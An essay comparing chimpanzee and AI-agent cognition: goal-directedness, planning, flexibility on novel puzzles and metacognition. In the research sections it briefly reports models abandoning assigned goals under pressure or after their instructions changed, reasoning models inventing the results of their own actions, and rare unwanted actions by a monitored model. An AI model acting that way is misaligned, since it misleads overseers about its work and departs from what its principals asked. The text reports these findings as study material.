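A full stomach might also make an animal press less, whatever it knows about the lever. *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* controlled for this by giving mice an hour with either the pellets they had worked for or their ordinary grain, then five minutes with the lever. The next day each mouse got the other food. Both meals are filling, so if a mouse presses less only after eating the pellets, fullness can't be the reason.

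A separate test, called contingency degradation, covers the second part of the definition. The experimenter starts giving the animal pellets whether or not it presses the lever, and a goal-directed animal presses less because pressing no longer affects whether it gets pellets.

The same animal can pass the devaluation test at one stage of training and fail it at another. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats pressed less for a devalued reward after 16 training sessions, but devaluation made no difference after 31. Practice had presumably turned the action into a habit, as it does when someone drives to the office on a day off. Rats with only two or eight sessions also failed. The test therefore measures whether a particular action is goal-directed at a particular time, not whether the animal has goals at all.

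Most of these experiments have used rodents. The best-known evidence about apes comes from studies of whether they keep tools they will need later.

### Apes that save tools

In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get food out of a device. They then blocked the device and let each ape choose from a mixture of suitable and useless tools before sending it to a waiting room. Keepers cleared away whatever the ape had left behind. An hour later the ape could go back, but it could get the food only if it brought back a suitable tool. The apes did this more often than chance would predict, and one bonobo and one orangutan also did it after a 14-hour overnight delay.

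One objection is that the apes had used these tools to get food many times and may simply have liked holding them. Mulcahy and Call therefore tried a version with no device to use the tool on, in which an ape earned a reward for returning with the right tool. The apes brought the tool back less often, which suggests that expecting to use it mattered.

None of those animals was a chimpanzee, but in 2008 Mathias and Helena Osvath tested two chimpanzees and an orangutan in Sweden. The apes could choose a plastic hose that would let them suck up fruit soup about an hour later. They usually took the hose even when they could have had favourite fruit immediately. In the last experiment they chose between objects they had never seen, and tended to pick the one that would work as a straw. No earlier reward could have made that particular object attractive, though it may have reminded them of the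 hose.

Training makes many of these studies hard to interpret. In *Great apes can defer exchange*, chimpanzees and orangutans kept an object and later swapped it with a person for food, which apes in an earlier study had failed to do. But the researchers acknowledged that the apes might have chosen the object because it had so often led to food, and thought of the exchange only when they saw the person again. In that case, the apes would have seemed to plan without thinking ahead.

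Some psychologists set a stricter standard. Under the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* discusses, true planning means providing for a need that one doesn't feel yet. A hungry ape that saves a tool for getting food doesn't meet this standard, but an ape that saved a straw for the next day's thirst just after drinking its fill would. This reverses the devaluation test, which measures whether an animal stops working for something it no longer wants. To meet the stricter standard, the animal must work for something it doesn't want now but will want later.

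*An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* (Mulcahy, 2018) comes close to testing contingency. It studied one orangutan who had started, without training, to hang up a raking tool between uses. He mostly did so when he could expect to need it again, and rarely when there would be nothing more to rake in. The tool's unusual size or weight may also have prompted him to hang it up.

Apes sometimes prepare in more natural settings too. In *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use*, some bonobos arrived at an experimental device already carrying tools or suitable materials. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* reports that the males' long calls indicate where they will travel for about the next day, and that other orangutans adjust their movements in response.

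People don't always plan as well as these tests assume. Martin-Ordas (2020), in *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, gave four- and five-year-olds and young adults a problem that needed two tools, based on one that wild chimpanzees face. The adults solved it, but adults and children alike had trouble picking out both tools before they started. An ape that fetches its second tool only after using the first may be planning about as far ahead as many people would.

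Whether animals can plan for specific future events is still disputed. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) wrote in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* that two decades of research had produced no consensus.

### The chimpanzee that stored stones

The most famous example of ape planning was observed outside an experiment. Santino, a male chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, used to throw stones at visitors. In 2009 Mathias Osvath reported that he prepared for this by collecting stones from the water around his island before the zoo opened and piling them on the side facing the visitors. He also knocked loose pieces off the concrete and added them to the piles.

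Keepers described Santino as calm when he collected the stones and agitated when he threw them hours later. If they were right, he was preparing for a state he wasn't yet in, which animals can't do according to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. He also didn't stockpile stones during the months when the zoo was closed, so his behaviour changed when there were no visitors to throw at.

Critics replied that nobody had recorded how the habit began. Santino might have thrown whatever stones were lying around, enjoyed the visitors' reaction, and gradually come to pick up stones because doing so had preceded that reaction. Osvath and Elin Karvonen later reported that he had begun to hide stones under hay and behind logs, near where visitors would stand. A new method of concealment is harder to explain as an old habit, but all of this evidence comes from one chimpanzee.

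### Tomasello on ape agency

In a 2022 book on the evolution of agency, Michael Tomasello describes four ways of controlling behaviour, each more complex than the last. Early vertebrates, which he models on lizards, pursue goals and adjust to obstacles but plan very little. Mammals such as squirrels imagine possible actions and compare them before acting. Great apes also monitor their own decisions and understand some of the causes behind events, including other animals' goals. Humans also form joint goals and hold each other to them. If two people are carrying a sofa, for example, neither can put down their end and leave without an explanation.

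On this account, a chimpanzee is a more sophisticated agent than a rat that passes the devaluation test, because the chimpanzee can notice partway through a plan that it is going badly and reconsider. Tomasello's sequence resembles the ladder, and Hodos and Campbell's objection applies to its use of living animals, since no ape descends from a squirrel. But Tomasello ranks only the control of behaviour, and he explains what changes at each step.

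Language model agents don't fit Tomasello's sequence well. They can write out several plans and compare them, which he associates with mammals and apes, but they lack the hunger and fear that even a lizard has.

### Do language models use their abilities?

An agent that fails a task may lack the skill or may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as:

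GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A model that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if its abilities are poor.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. Suppose the three available blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres tall. Random pairs would make towers averaging 16 centimetres. If the model measures well enough to average 17.8 but averages only 17.2, it has gained 1.2 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 1.8, so its score is 0.67. A model that measured less accurately, and could average 17.2 at best, would score 1 for the same towers.

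Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of the task separately. A single reading of an 8-centimetre block was typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, but averaging 16 readings would reduce the error to about 0.2. Models took more readings when they only had to estimate a block's height than when the estimate was a step towards building something. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Three of its readings were above 10 centimetres, although no block was that tall.

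Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests the measure captures something stable. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models dated from early 2025 or before. The researchers left out reasoning models because they often invented the results of their own actions.

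A model can also score low because it didn't work out how the parts fitted together, though Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always had the right approach. The closest thing to a devaluation test for AI comes from separate research on whether agents stick to the goals people give them.

### Goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The available stocks made it impossible to do both. The models then received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal, but no instruction to switch. The drift score was the fall, under this pressure, in the share of the budget that went to stocks that suited the assigned goal. A model that put 80 per cent into them without pressure and 60 per cent with it scored 0.2.

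All four models drifted from their goals to some extent. When the prompt only stated the goal of maximising profits, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. They were much lower when the prompt also told the model to use its whole budget for profit and ignore emissions. With strong instructions and suitable software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Arike and colleagues linked drift to the models' tendency to continue whatever pattern the text contained, which increased as the text grew.

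*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the same kind of pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of trading. But many of them drifted when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that had already abandoned its goal. GPT-5.1 was the only model to resist consistently. Several others identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

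In another version, each model pursued profits for 15 rounds, then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profits, although a version of Sonnet that reasoned before answering generally switched. This persistence looks much like that of the rats after 31 sessions, which continued the old behaviour after its outcome had lost its value. One difference is that the researchers didn't announce the change in instructions, so a model might have taken its own earlier trades as evidence that profits were still the aim.

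Drift doesn't necessarily keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that it levelled off in long conversations, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level. This could happen if, for example, each turn added 10 points of drift and the model corrected 20 per cent of what was there before. Drift would then settle at 50 points, where the model corrects as much as each turn adds. If reminders raised the correction to 50 per cent, it would settle at 20.

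*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that irrelevant cues resembling goals could mislead its agent, though the agent coped with changes to the environment that left the task equally hard.

Both chimpanzees and models therefore seem to act to bring about outcomes at least some of the time. The evidence for models is more systematic, since researchers can reverse a model's goal and rerun the same situation repeatedly. The evidence for chimpanzees covers more natural goals but far fewer individuals.

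### Long projects

Agents have a clear advantage in the length of the projects they can carry out. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance jobs, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. The score is the percentage of jobs on which human judges rate the agent's work at least as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the results up to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the later ones.

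| Agent | Jobs done at least as well as by the professional |
| --- | --- |
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

Some of the early improvement came from better software. In the tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, each agent had up to 24 hours per job, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work until it was good enough or the budget ran out.

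A failed job doesn't usually mean that the agent lost track of its goal. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful at jobs that took professionals longer. Their weaknesses seemed to be in particular skills. They took minutes to finish some coding and digital art jobs that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

In software, length is a better guide to difficulty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, times skilled people on programming and similar tasks, then fits a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as the human time increases. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people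 on tasks they complete. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks close to that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown very quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

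*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest evaluation, which added longer tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a rate equivalent to tenfold growth in a year.

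The exact horizon lengths are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error in those times could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam showed with data from OpenAI and Google that the tasks agents complete in everyday research are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest.

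Agents also do worse when results are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even so, no ape study shows anything like a week-long project. The longest delay in Mulcahy and Call's experiments was 14 hours, and Santino's stones lay in their piles for a few hours. Chimpanzees compete for rank over months and years, but a long series of short-term decisions could produce the same behaviour. By contrast, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand other agents.

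AI agents get help that chimpanzees don't. An agent's goal stays in its instructions, which it can reread, and it can save its progress in external notes. The software also repeatedly prompts it for the next step. A chimpanzee that is saving a tool has to remember why it is doing so, even as it gets bored, plays or quarrels with its companions.

### Assigned goals and evolved ones

The chimpanzee Santino collected stones without being asked. Chimpanzees get hungry, look for company and defend their rank whether or not a person is present. An AI agent starts working because a user or a program gave it a task, and usually stops when the task is done.

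This leads some people to argue that an agent's goals aren't really its own. A satnav works out a route to the airport and finds another when a road is closed, but only the driver wants to get there. In the investment experiment, rewriting a few lines was enough to shift some models' focus from profits to emissions. New instructions wouldn't stop a hungry chimpanzee from wanting food. Failure also doesn't harm the agent, whereas a chimpanzee that keeps failing to find food will starve.

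The usual reply is that animals get their goals from evolution, so if a goal had to have no outside source to be real, no animal would have any. Chimpanzees didn't choose to like figs, but inherited the liking because natural selection favoured ancestors that ate well. People also take on goals from others. When a client asks an accountant for a tax return, we don't say that the accountant only appears to be trying to finish it.

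This reply is convincing about where goals come from, because the devaluation test measures only whether the expected outcome controls the action, regardless of the goal's origin. Being easy to change doesn't make a goal unreal either. An experimenter can change a rat's goal with an hour of free pellets, much as a researcher can change a model's goal by editing its instructions.

Training can also give models tendencies that no user asked for. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block 16 times. They compare this to animals, which balance any goal against the need to save energy. In Arike and colleagues' experiment, models with the simple prompt drifted further from the goal of making profits than from the goal of keeping emissions low. That might reflect a preference acquired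 in training, though the messages in favour of cutting emissions may have been more persuasive.

A chimpanzee's needs persist without any instruction, unlike an agent's task. Hunger comes back every day and competes with fear and the need for sleep and company. A developer could tell an agent to run indefinitely and look for useful work, and it might then do a great deal without further prompting, but it would still be following a standing instruction.

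An assigned goal can still lead to actions that the person who assigned it didn't want. When Anthropic monitored its Mythos 5.1 model, it found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it checked. The model took these actions to complete the user's task, not to pursue a separate goal.

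## Flexibility

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. He wanted to separate this efficiency from skill itself, because a program with enough training games or built-in rules can play chess well even if it could never learn anything else. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and can probably learn other things too.

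In simplified form, a system's score on one task is:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The full measure weights each task by its value and averages over a chosen set of tasks. Prior knowledge is the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system already contains, and experience is the relevant new information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution is still missing given the system's starting knowledge and the simplest method that worked during practice. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game has nothing left to work out, so it scores zero.

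Suppose a solution takes 100 bits to write down. Learner A starts with 60 of them and gets 20 from practice, a total of 0.8 of the solution's length. Learner B starts with 10 and gets 40 from practice, a total of 0.5. If they reach the same skill and the difficulty is equal, B scores 1.6 times as high (0.8 / 0.5) despite needing twice as much practice. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that this kind of efficiency is a sign of intelligence but casts doubt on whether intelligence consists only of that.

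The formula is hard to apply to animals because we don't know what they start with. Archerfish spit water at insects to knock them down, and this is mostly inborn. Orangutans don't normally spit water to get food, so one that does to solve a puzzle has probably worked out the solution. Someone who saw only the spitting couldn't tell which animal had worked it out and which was born doing it.

Chollet admits that fully measuring prior knowledge is impractical, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. For people, he suggests a short list called core knowledge, which covers objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. He thinks other primates share most of it, because evolution can only pass on information that stays useful for a very long time.

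### Peanuts and traps

In 2007 Natacha Mendes and colleagues showed five orangutans at Leipzig Zoo a peanut floating in a clear tube, too far down to reach. All five fetched water in their mouths and spat it into the tube until the peanut was within reach. *Comparing the Performances of Apes (Gorilla gorilla, Pan troglodytes, Pongo pygmaeus)* (Hanus, Mendes and colleagues, 2011) reports the same test with chimpanzees. The Leipzig chimpanzees had eight attempts each, with a water dispenser within a metre of the tube. Some took water and spat it at the experimenter, but none spat any into the tube.

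The familiar dispenser may have been the obstacle. A chimpanzee called Frodo learned to use water from a bottle, a hose and a new dispenser, but never from the old dispenser. When the researchers also gave the other chimpanzees a new dispenser, five of 19 spat water into the tube, all using water from the new dispenser. People have a similar weakness, called functional fixedness, which makes it hard to see a new use for a familiar object.

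The trap tube tests whether an animal understands what will happen to food as it moves. The animal has to use a stick to push a treat out of a clear tube, choosing the side that keeps the treat from falling into a hole in the floor. In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi, 1995), only two of the chimpanzees learned to do this reliably. *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed* (Seed, Call and colleagues, 2009) used a version that needed no stick, and every chimpanzee learned it.

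| Task | Chimpanzees that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Floating peanut, Leipzig, old dispenser | 0 of 19 |
| Floating peanut, Leipzig, new dispenser added | 2 of 19 |
| Floating peanut, Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda | 5 of 25 |
| Trap tube with a stick (Horner and Whiten) | 2 of 6 |
| Trap box without a stick (Seed and colleagues) | 8 of 8, after 40 to 100 trials |

Four of the five successful Ngamba chimpanzees got the peanut on their first attempt, so trial and error over many sessions can't explain their success. Eight per cent of four-year-olds, 42 per cent of six-year-olds and 58 per cent of eight-year-olds solved the peanut problem. The children could pour water from a jug, while the chimpanzees needed up to 12 mouthfuls, and several of them gave up after starting correctly. Hanus and colleagues therefore think their results underestimate the apes.

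### Causes or visible patterns

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli has long argued that apes learn patterns in what they can see but don't understand the hidden causes. A chimpanzee might learn to push food away from a hole without understanding that unsupported things fall. In the 2008 paper *Darwin's mistake*, Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Povinelli argued that only humans reinterpret what they see in terms of unobservable causes and abstract roles, and that this is a deep difference between humans and all other animals.

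*Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reviews experiments in which chimpanzees that had learned to avoid the trap often kept avoiding it after researchers turned it upside down, which made it harmless. This is weak evidence that they were following a rule without understanding it, because avoiding a harmless trap has no downside, and Francisco Silva and colleagues found in 2005 that human adults often did it too.

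Seed and colleagues found evidence for both sides. Only one chimpanzee transferred what it had learned to two tasks that shared no visual cue with the first, but a rule about appearances can't easily explain its success. On another new task, chimpanzees with experience of the trap box did better than those without it, and the researchers concluded that the experienced chimpanzees had learned something about how the objects worked.

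*Abstract Knowledge in the Broken-String Problem* tested whether apes could tell which of two strings was still connected to food. Eight of 12 apes learned this quickly when they could see the strings, but they did worse when a cover hid the connection. That fits Povinelli's view, although having to remember or imagine the hidden connection also makes the task harder. However, Völter (2016) reports in *Great apes and children infer causal relations* that apes can work out some causes by noticing which events occur together.

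In a reply to *Darwin's mistake*, Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie agreed that reasoning about relations is central to human success, but they thought language was responsible for much of the difference between humans and apes. They argued that symbols can also help apes reason about relations. If they are right, some of the gap comes from culture.

Povinelli and Henley (2020) complain that researchers still confuse what an animal's behaviour achieves with how the animal represents the problem. A distinction in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (Seed, 2011) may help. Knowing that wind shakes branches, and not the reverse, is different from knowing that solid objects can't pass through each other. An ape could know a lot about how objects behave and still be poor at working out what caused an event.

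### Sticking with a known method

Chimpanzees can be reluctant to give up a method they know. In a 2008 experiment by Sarah Marshall-Pescini and Andrew Whiten, young chimpanzees learned to dip a stick into a box for honey. They then watched a person use the stick to open the box, which gave access to more honey and some nuts, but they mostly kept dipping. In a study by Hrubesch and colleagues, some chimpanzees had been shaking food out of a device. When the researchers made shaking impossible, they failed to switch to a method they could see other chimpanzees using.

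This stubbornness may help explain why chimpanzee technology improves so little, since a better technique can't spread if nobody adopts it. But some of it may be due to the test equipment. Jacobson and Hopper (2019), in *Hardly habitual*, gave six chimpanzees and seven gorillas a clear tube in which straws held up a reward. The apes could see which straws mattered, and they were more flexible than earlier studies suggested. *Great apes selectively retrieve relevant memories to guide action* describes the evidence as divided, with some studies finding flexibility and others finding that apes repeat old solutions to new problems.

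### New rules on a screen

Chollet created a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test AI on problems that neither the system nor its developers had seen. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language and little knowledge beyond the core list. Language models did badly until developers trained them to reason at length before answering.

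ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, has interactive games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed when they first played the game. The scores below come from ARC Prize, Faisal and Zeng, and Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

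| Test | Date | System | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Best competition entry | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning kept between requests | 99.9% |
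| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's preferred software | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a common failure in which a model understands the immediate effect of an action but misunderstands the game as a whole. Astra mostly avoided this. It kept compact notes on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. When its reasoning was kept between requests, it used about half as many actions per level as the median person, and it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning setting, including none.

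The human figures come from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize didn't select for skill at puzzles. People can solve all the games. Astra learns from fewer actions than people do, but it costs much more. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, enough to pay for about 1,470 human attempts.

Smaller systems can do well too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open model that ran offline on one graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. The model tested its guesses a few actions at a time and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, but its weights were not trained on the test games.

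It is harder to say how new these games are to the models. Zeng and colleagues raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent with software that made it write each game's rules as a program and test them. But developers can play the public games, and the researchers reran games with low scores and kept the better result. Even the hidden puzzles may be more familiar than they look. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that performance still depended on how much relevant knowledge a model had, and that a Gemini model used ARC's standard colour names although the prompt contained only numbers, presumably because it had seen similar puzzles in training. Astra still had to discover the particular rules of each hidden game, which is strong evidence of flexibility.

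### Robots and models of the physical world

LeCun, who denies that general intelligence exists, argues that language models lack a good model of the physical world because text leaves out most of what a child learns by looking and touching. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. He wants AI to learn from video by predicting what happens next, leaving out unpredictable details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. A robot could use these predictions to compare actions before trying one.

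V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025, is a partial test of this idea. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta reported that robot arms using it could pick up and move unfamiliar objects in new places 65 to 80 per cent of the time. This shows flexibility with new objects and places, but only within a narrow set of actions.

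Astra's success weakens the claim that language models can't build a model of an unfamiliar world, at least when that world has exact rules. Physical objects, such as a wet cup, are harder to describe in a few lines of notation. The company Physical Intelligence showed in 2025 that its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never seen, but the low success rate on household tasks mentioned earlier suggests that reliable housework is still far off. The 2019 and 2024 AIs that took the Animal-AI tests also struggled with simulated bodies, though newer models might do much better.

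### Three kinds of novelty

| What is new | Chimpanzee | AI | Who adapts better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbols and rules | Ai needed 57 daily sessions to learn symbols for eight objects | Astra needed fewer actions than most people in unfamiliar games | AI, by a wide margin |
| Physical objects | About a fifth of the Ngamba chimpanzees solved the peanut problem | Robots can handle some new objects but are unreliable | Probably the chimpanzee |
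| Body or habitat | Can live in an unfamiliar forest and feed with an injured hand | Robots can adjust to some damage and some new rooms | The chimpanzee |

A language model could easily explain how to get the peanut, but the problem isn't new to it. Its training text includes papers about the peanut experiment and Aesop's fable about a crow that raises the water in a pitcher by dropping in stones. A robot would still have to find the water, carry it and pour it into a narrow tube. The chimpanzee has to think of the idea, but it already has a body it can control.

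Chimpanzees also cope with large changes to their lives. In the late 1960s the Frankfurt Zoological Society released captive chimpanzees on Rubondo Island in Lake Victoria, where none had lived before, and their descendants are still there. In Uganda's Budongo Forest, Emma Stokes and Richard Byrne found that chimpanzees with hands maimed by snares had adapted how they prepared leaves to eat. Robots can do something similar on a small scale. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues showed that a six-legged robot could find a new way to walk within about two minutes of damage to a leg, but it had started with thousands of gaits computed in simulation.

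The order reverses because chimpanzees and language models each do best at what their past has prepared them for. Chimpanzees evolved to deal with branches, bodies and forests, while developers trained language models extensively on symbols. Human flexibility is uneven for the same reason. Chollet notes that people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, which resembles ordinary navigation. When they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

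### Counting what came before

If we count only the examples used after a task begins, a chimpanzee that gets the peanut on its first attempt has used none, and Astra has used very few. An employer who wants to know how much instruction a system will need should count this way. But this count tells us little about how efficiently the system learned the knowledge and skills it already had.

Evolution and training are hard to compare because they leave different records. A chimpanzee's genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in roughly 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or about 2,700 times as much. The model can therefore start with far more information, but the information in the genome came from hundreds of millions of years of trial and error across an enormous number of animals.

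Chollet's formula counts information that is relevant to the task, not the effort of acquiring it. Most of a chimpanzee's genome is irrelevant to a task with tubes, as are most of a model's weights to a particular game. It makes little difference whether we call a model's training prior knowledge or experience, since the formula adds the two, although a slow learner counts as having more experience if we start from the beginning of training. The main difficulty is that nobody can measure how much of what a model or an ape has learned is relevant.

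We can at least ask whether anything in the learner's past prepared it for this kind of problem. Chimpanzees never had to get a peanut out of a plastic tube during their evolution, whereas AI developers had six months between the release of ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's results to train their models on similar games. In that respect, the chimpanzees' 20 per cent success rate at Ngamba is clearer evidence of flexibility than Astra's 99.9 per cent, even though Astra's achievement is much more impressive.

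A better comparison would use a problem that is new to both the chimpanzee and the AI. Chimpanzees can search for fruit in a virtual environment, so researchers could build one in which heavy objects float or food moves away when approached. They could then count how many attempts a chimpanzee and an AI each need to stop relying on the usual rules.

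## Metacognition

Metacognition means monitoring one's own knowledge and acting on it. A student uses it when they skip an exam question they can't answer, or reread a page because they notice they have stopped following it.

In November 2025 the Bloomberg columnist F. D. Flam, in *Chimps can do something that AI can't*, argued that chimpanzees have metacognition and that chatbots are poor at it. The column discussed a new study in *Science* in which chimpanzees changed their minds about where food was when they got better evidence. Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who studies children's learning, told Flam that the animals had to evaluate what they knew and what they didn't, and Brian Hare, an anthropologist at Duke University, agreed. Flam's own comparison with chatbots relies on a news report that their training rewards confident guesses and penalises honest uncertainty. The column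 quotes neither researcher on whether AI has metacognition.

The claim about chimpanzees depends on whether changing one's mind requires thinking about one's own beliefs. The claim about chatbots depends on whether they guess because they have no information about their own uncertainty or because they have it and don't use it.

### Boxes, rattles and a stone

Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues ran the study at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda. A chimpanzee got a clue about which box held food, chose a box, got another clue and could then choose again. The study had five experiments, with 15 to 23 chimpanzees in each (404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*). Seeing the food was the strongest clue, hearing it rattle came next, and traces such as crumbs were the weakest (Smithsonian magazine's *Chimpanzees Weigh Evidence to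 Make a Smart Choice*).

In the first two experiments, a strong clue pointed to one box and a weak clue to the other. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) reports that the 15 chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often when the weak clue came first. The weight they gave a clue depended on the other clue, since a rattle could count for less than a view of the food but more than a few crumbs. Engelmann thinks many other animals would pass this test (Krywko, 2025, *The evolution of rationality*).

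The third experiment used three boxes, with a strong clue for one, a weak clue for another and no clue for the third. The experimenter then took away the box with the strong clue. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue, so they had kept track of their second-best option.

The fourth experiment tested whether the chimpanzees could tell new evidence from old. After giving a chimpanzee a strong clue for one box and a weak clue for the other, the experimenter either rattled the box with the weak clue again or let the chimpanzee hear a second piece of food drop into it. Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* reports that the chimpanzees were more likely to switch to that box after the new sound than after the repeated one.

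In the fifth experiment, the researchers gave 22 chimpanzees a clue about which box held food, let them choose, and then in some trials gave them reason to doubt the clue. In the trials that used sight, the chimpanzee chose a box after seeing what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it. In the control condition the screen was clear, so the chimpanzee had no reason to doubt what it had seen. In the trials that used sound, the chimpanzee chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone, which would explain the rattle, or, as a control, a leaf, which wouldn't. The chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often after the picture or the stone than in the control conditions, and there was no sign that the effect differed between sight and sound. The leaf is a good control because a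 chimpanzee that switched whenever the experimenter produced an object would have switched after the leaf too.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why switching is rational in the last two experiments. Suppose a strong clue makes box A three times as likely as box B, and a weak clue makes B twice as likely as A. Together they give odds of 3 to 2 for A, a 60 per cent chance. Repeating the weak clue adds nothing, so the chimpanzee should stay with A. A new, independent weak clue for B changes the odds to 4 to 3 for B, so the chimpanzee should switch. If the strong clue instead turns out to be worthless, the original weak clue alone gives odds of 2 to 1 for B, and the chimpanzee should switch even though it has learned nothing new in favour of B.

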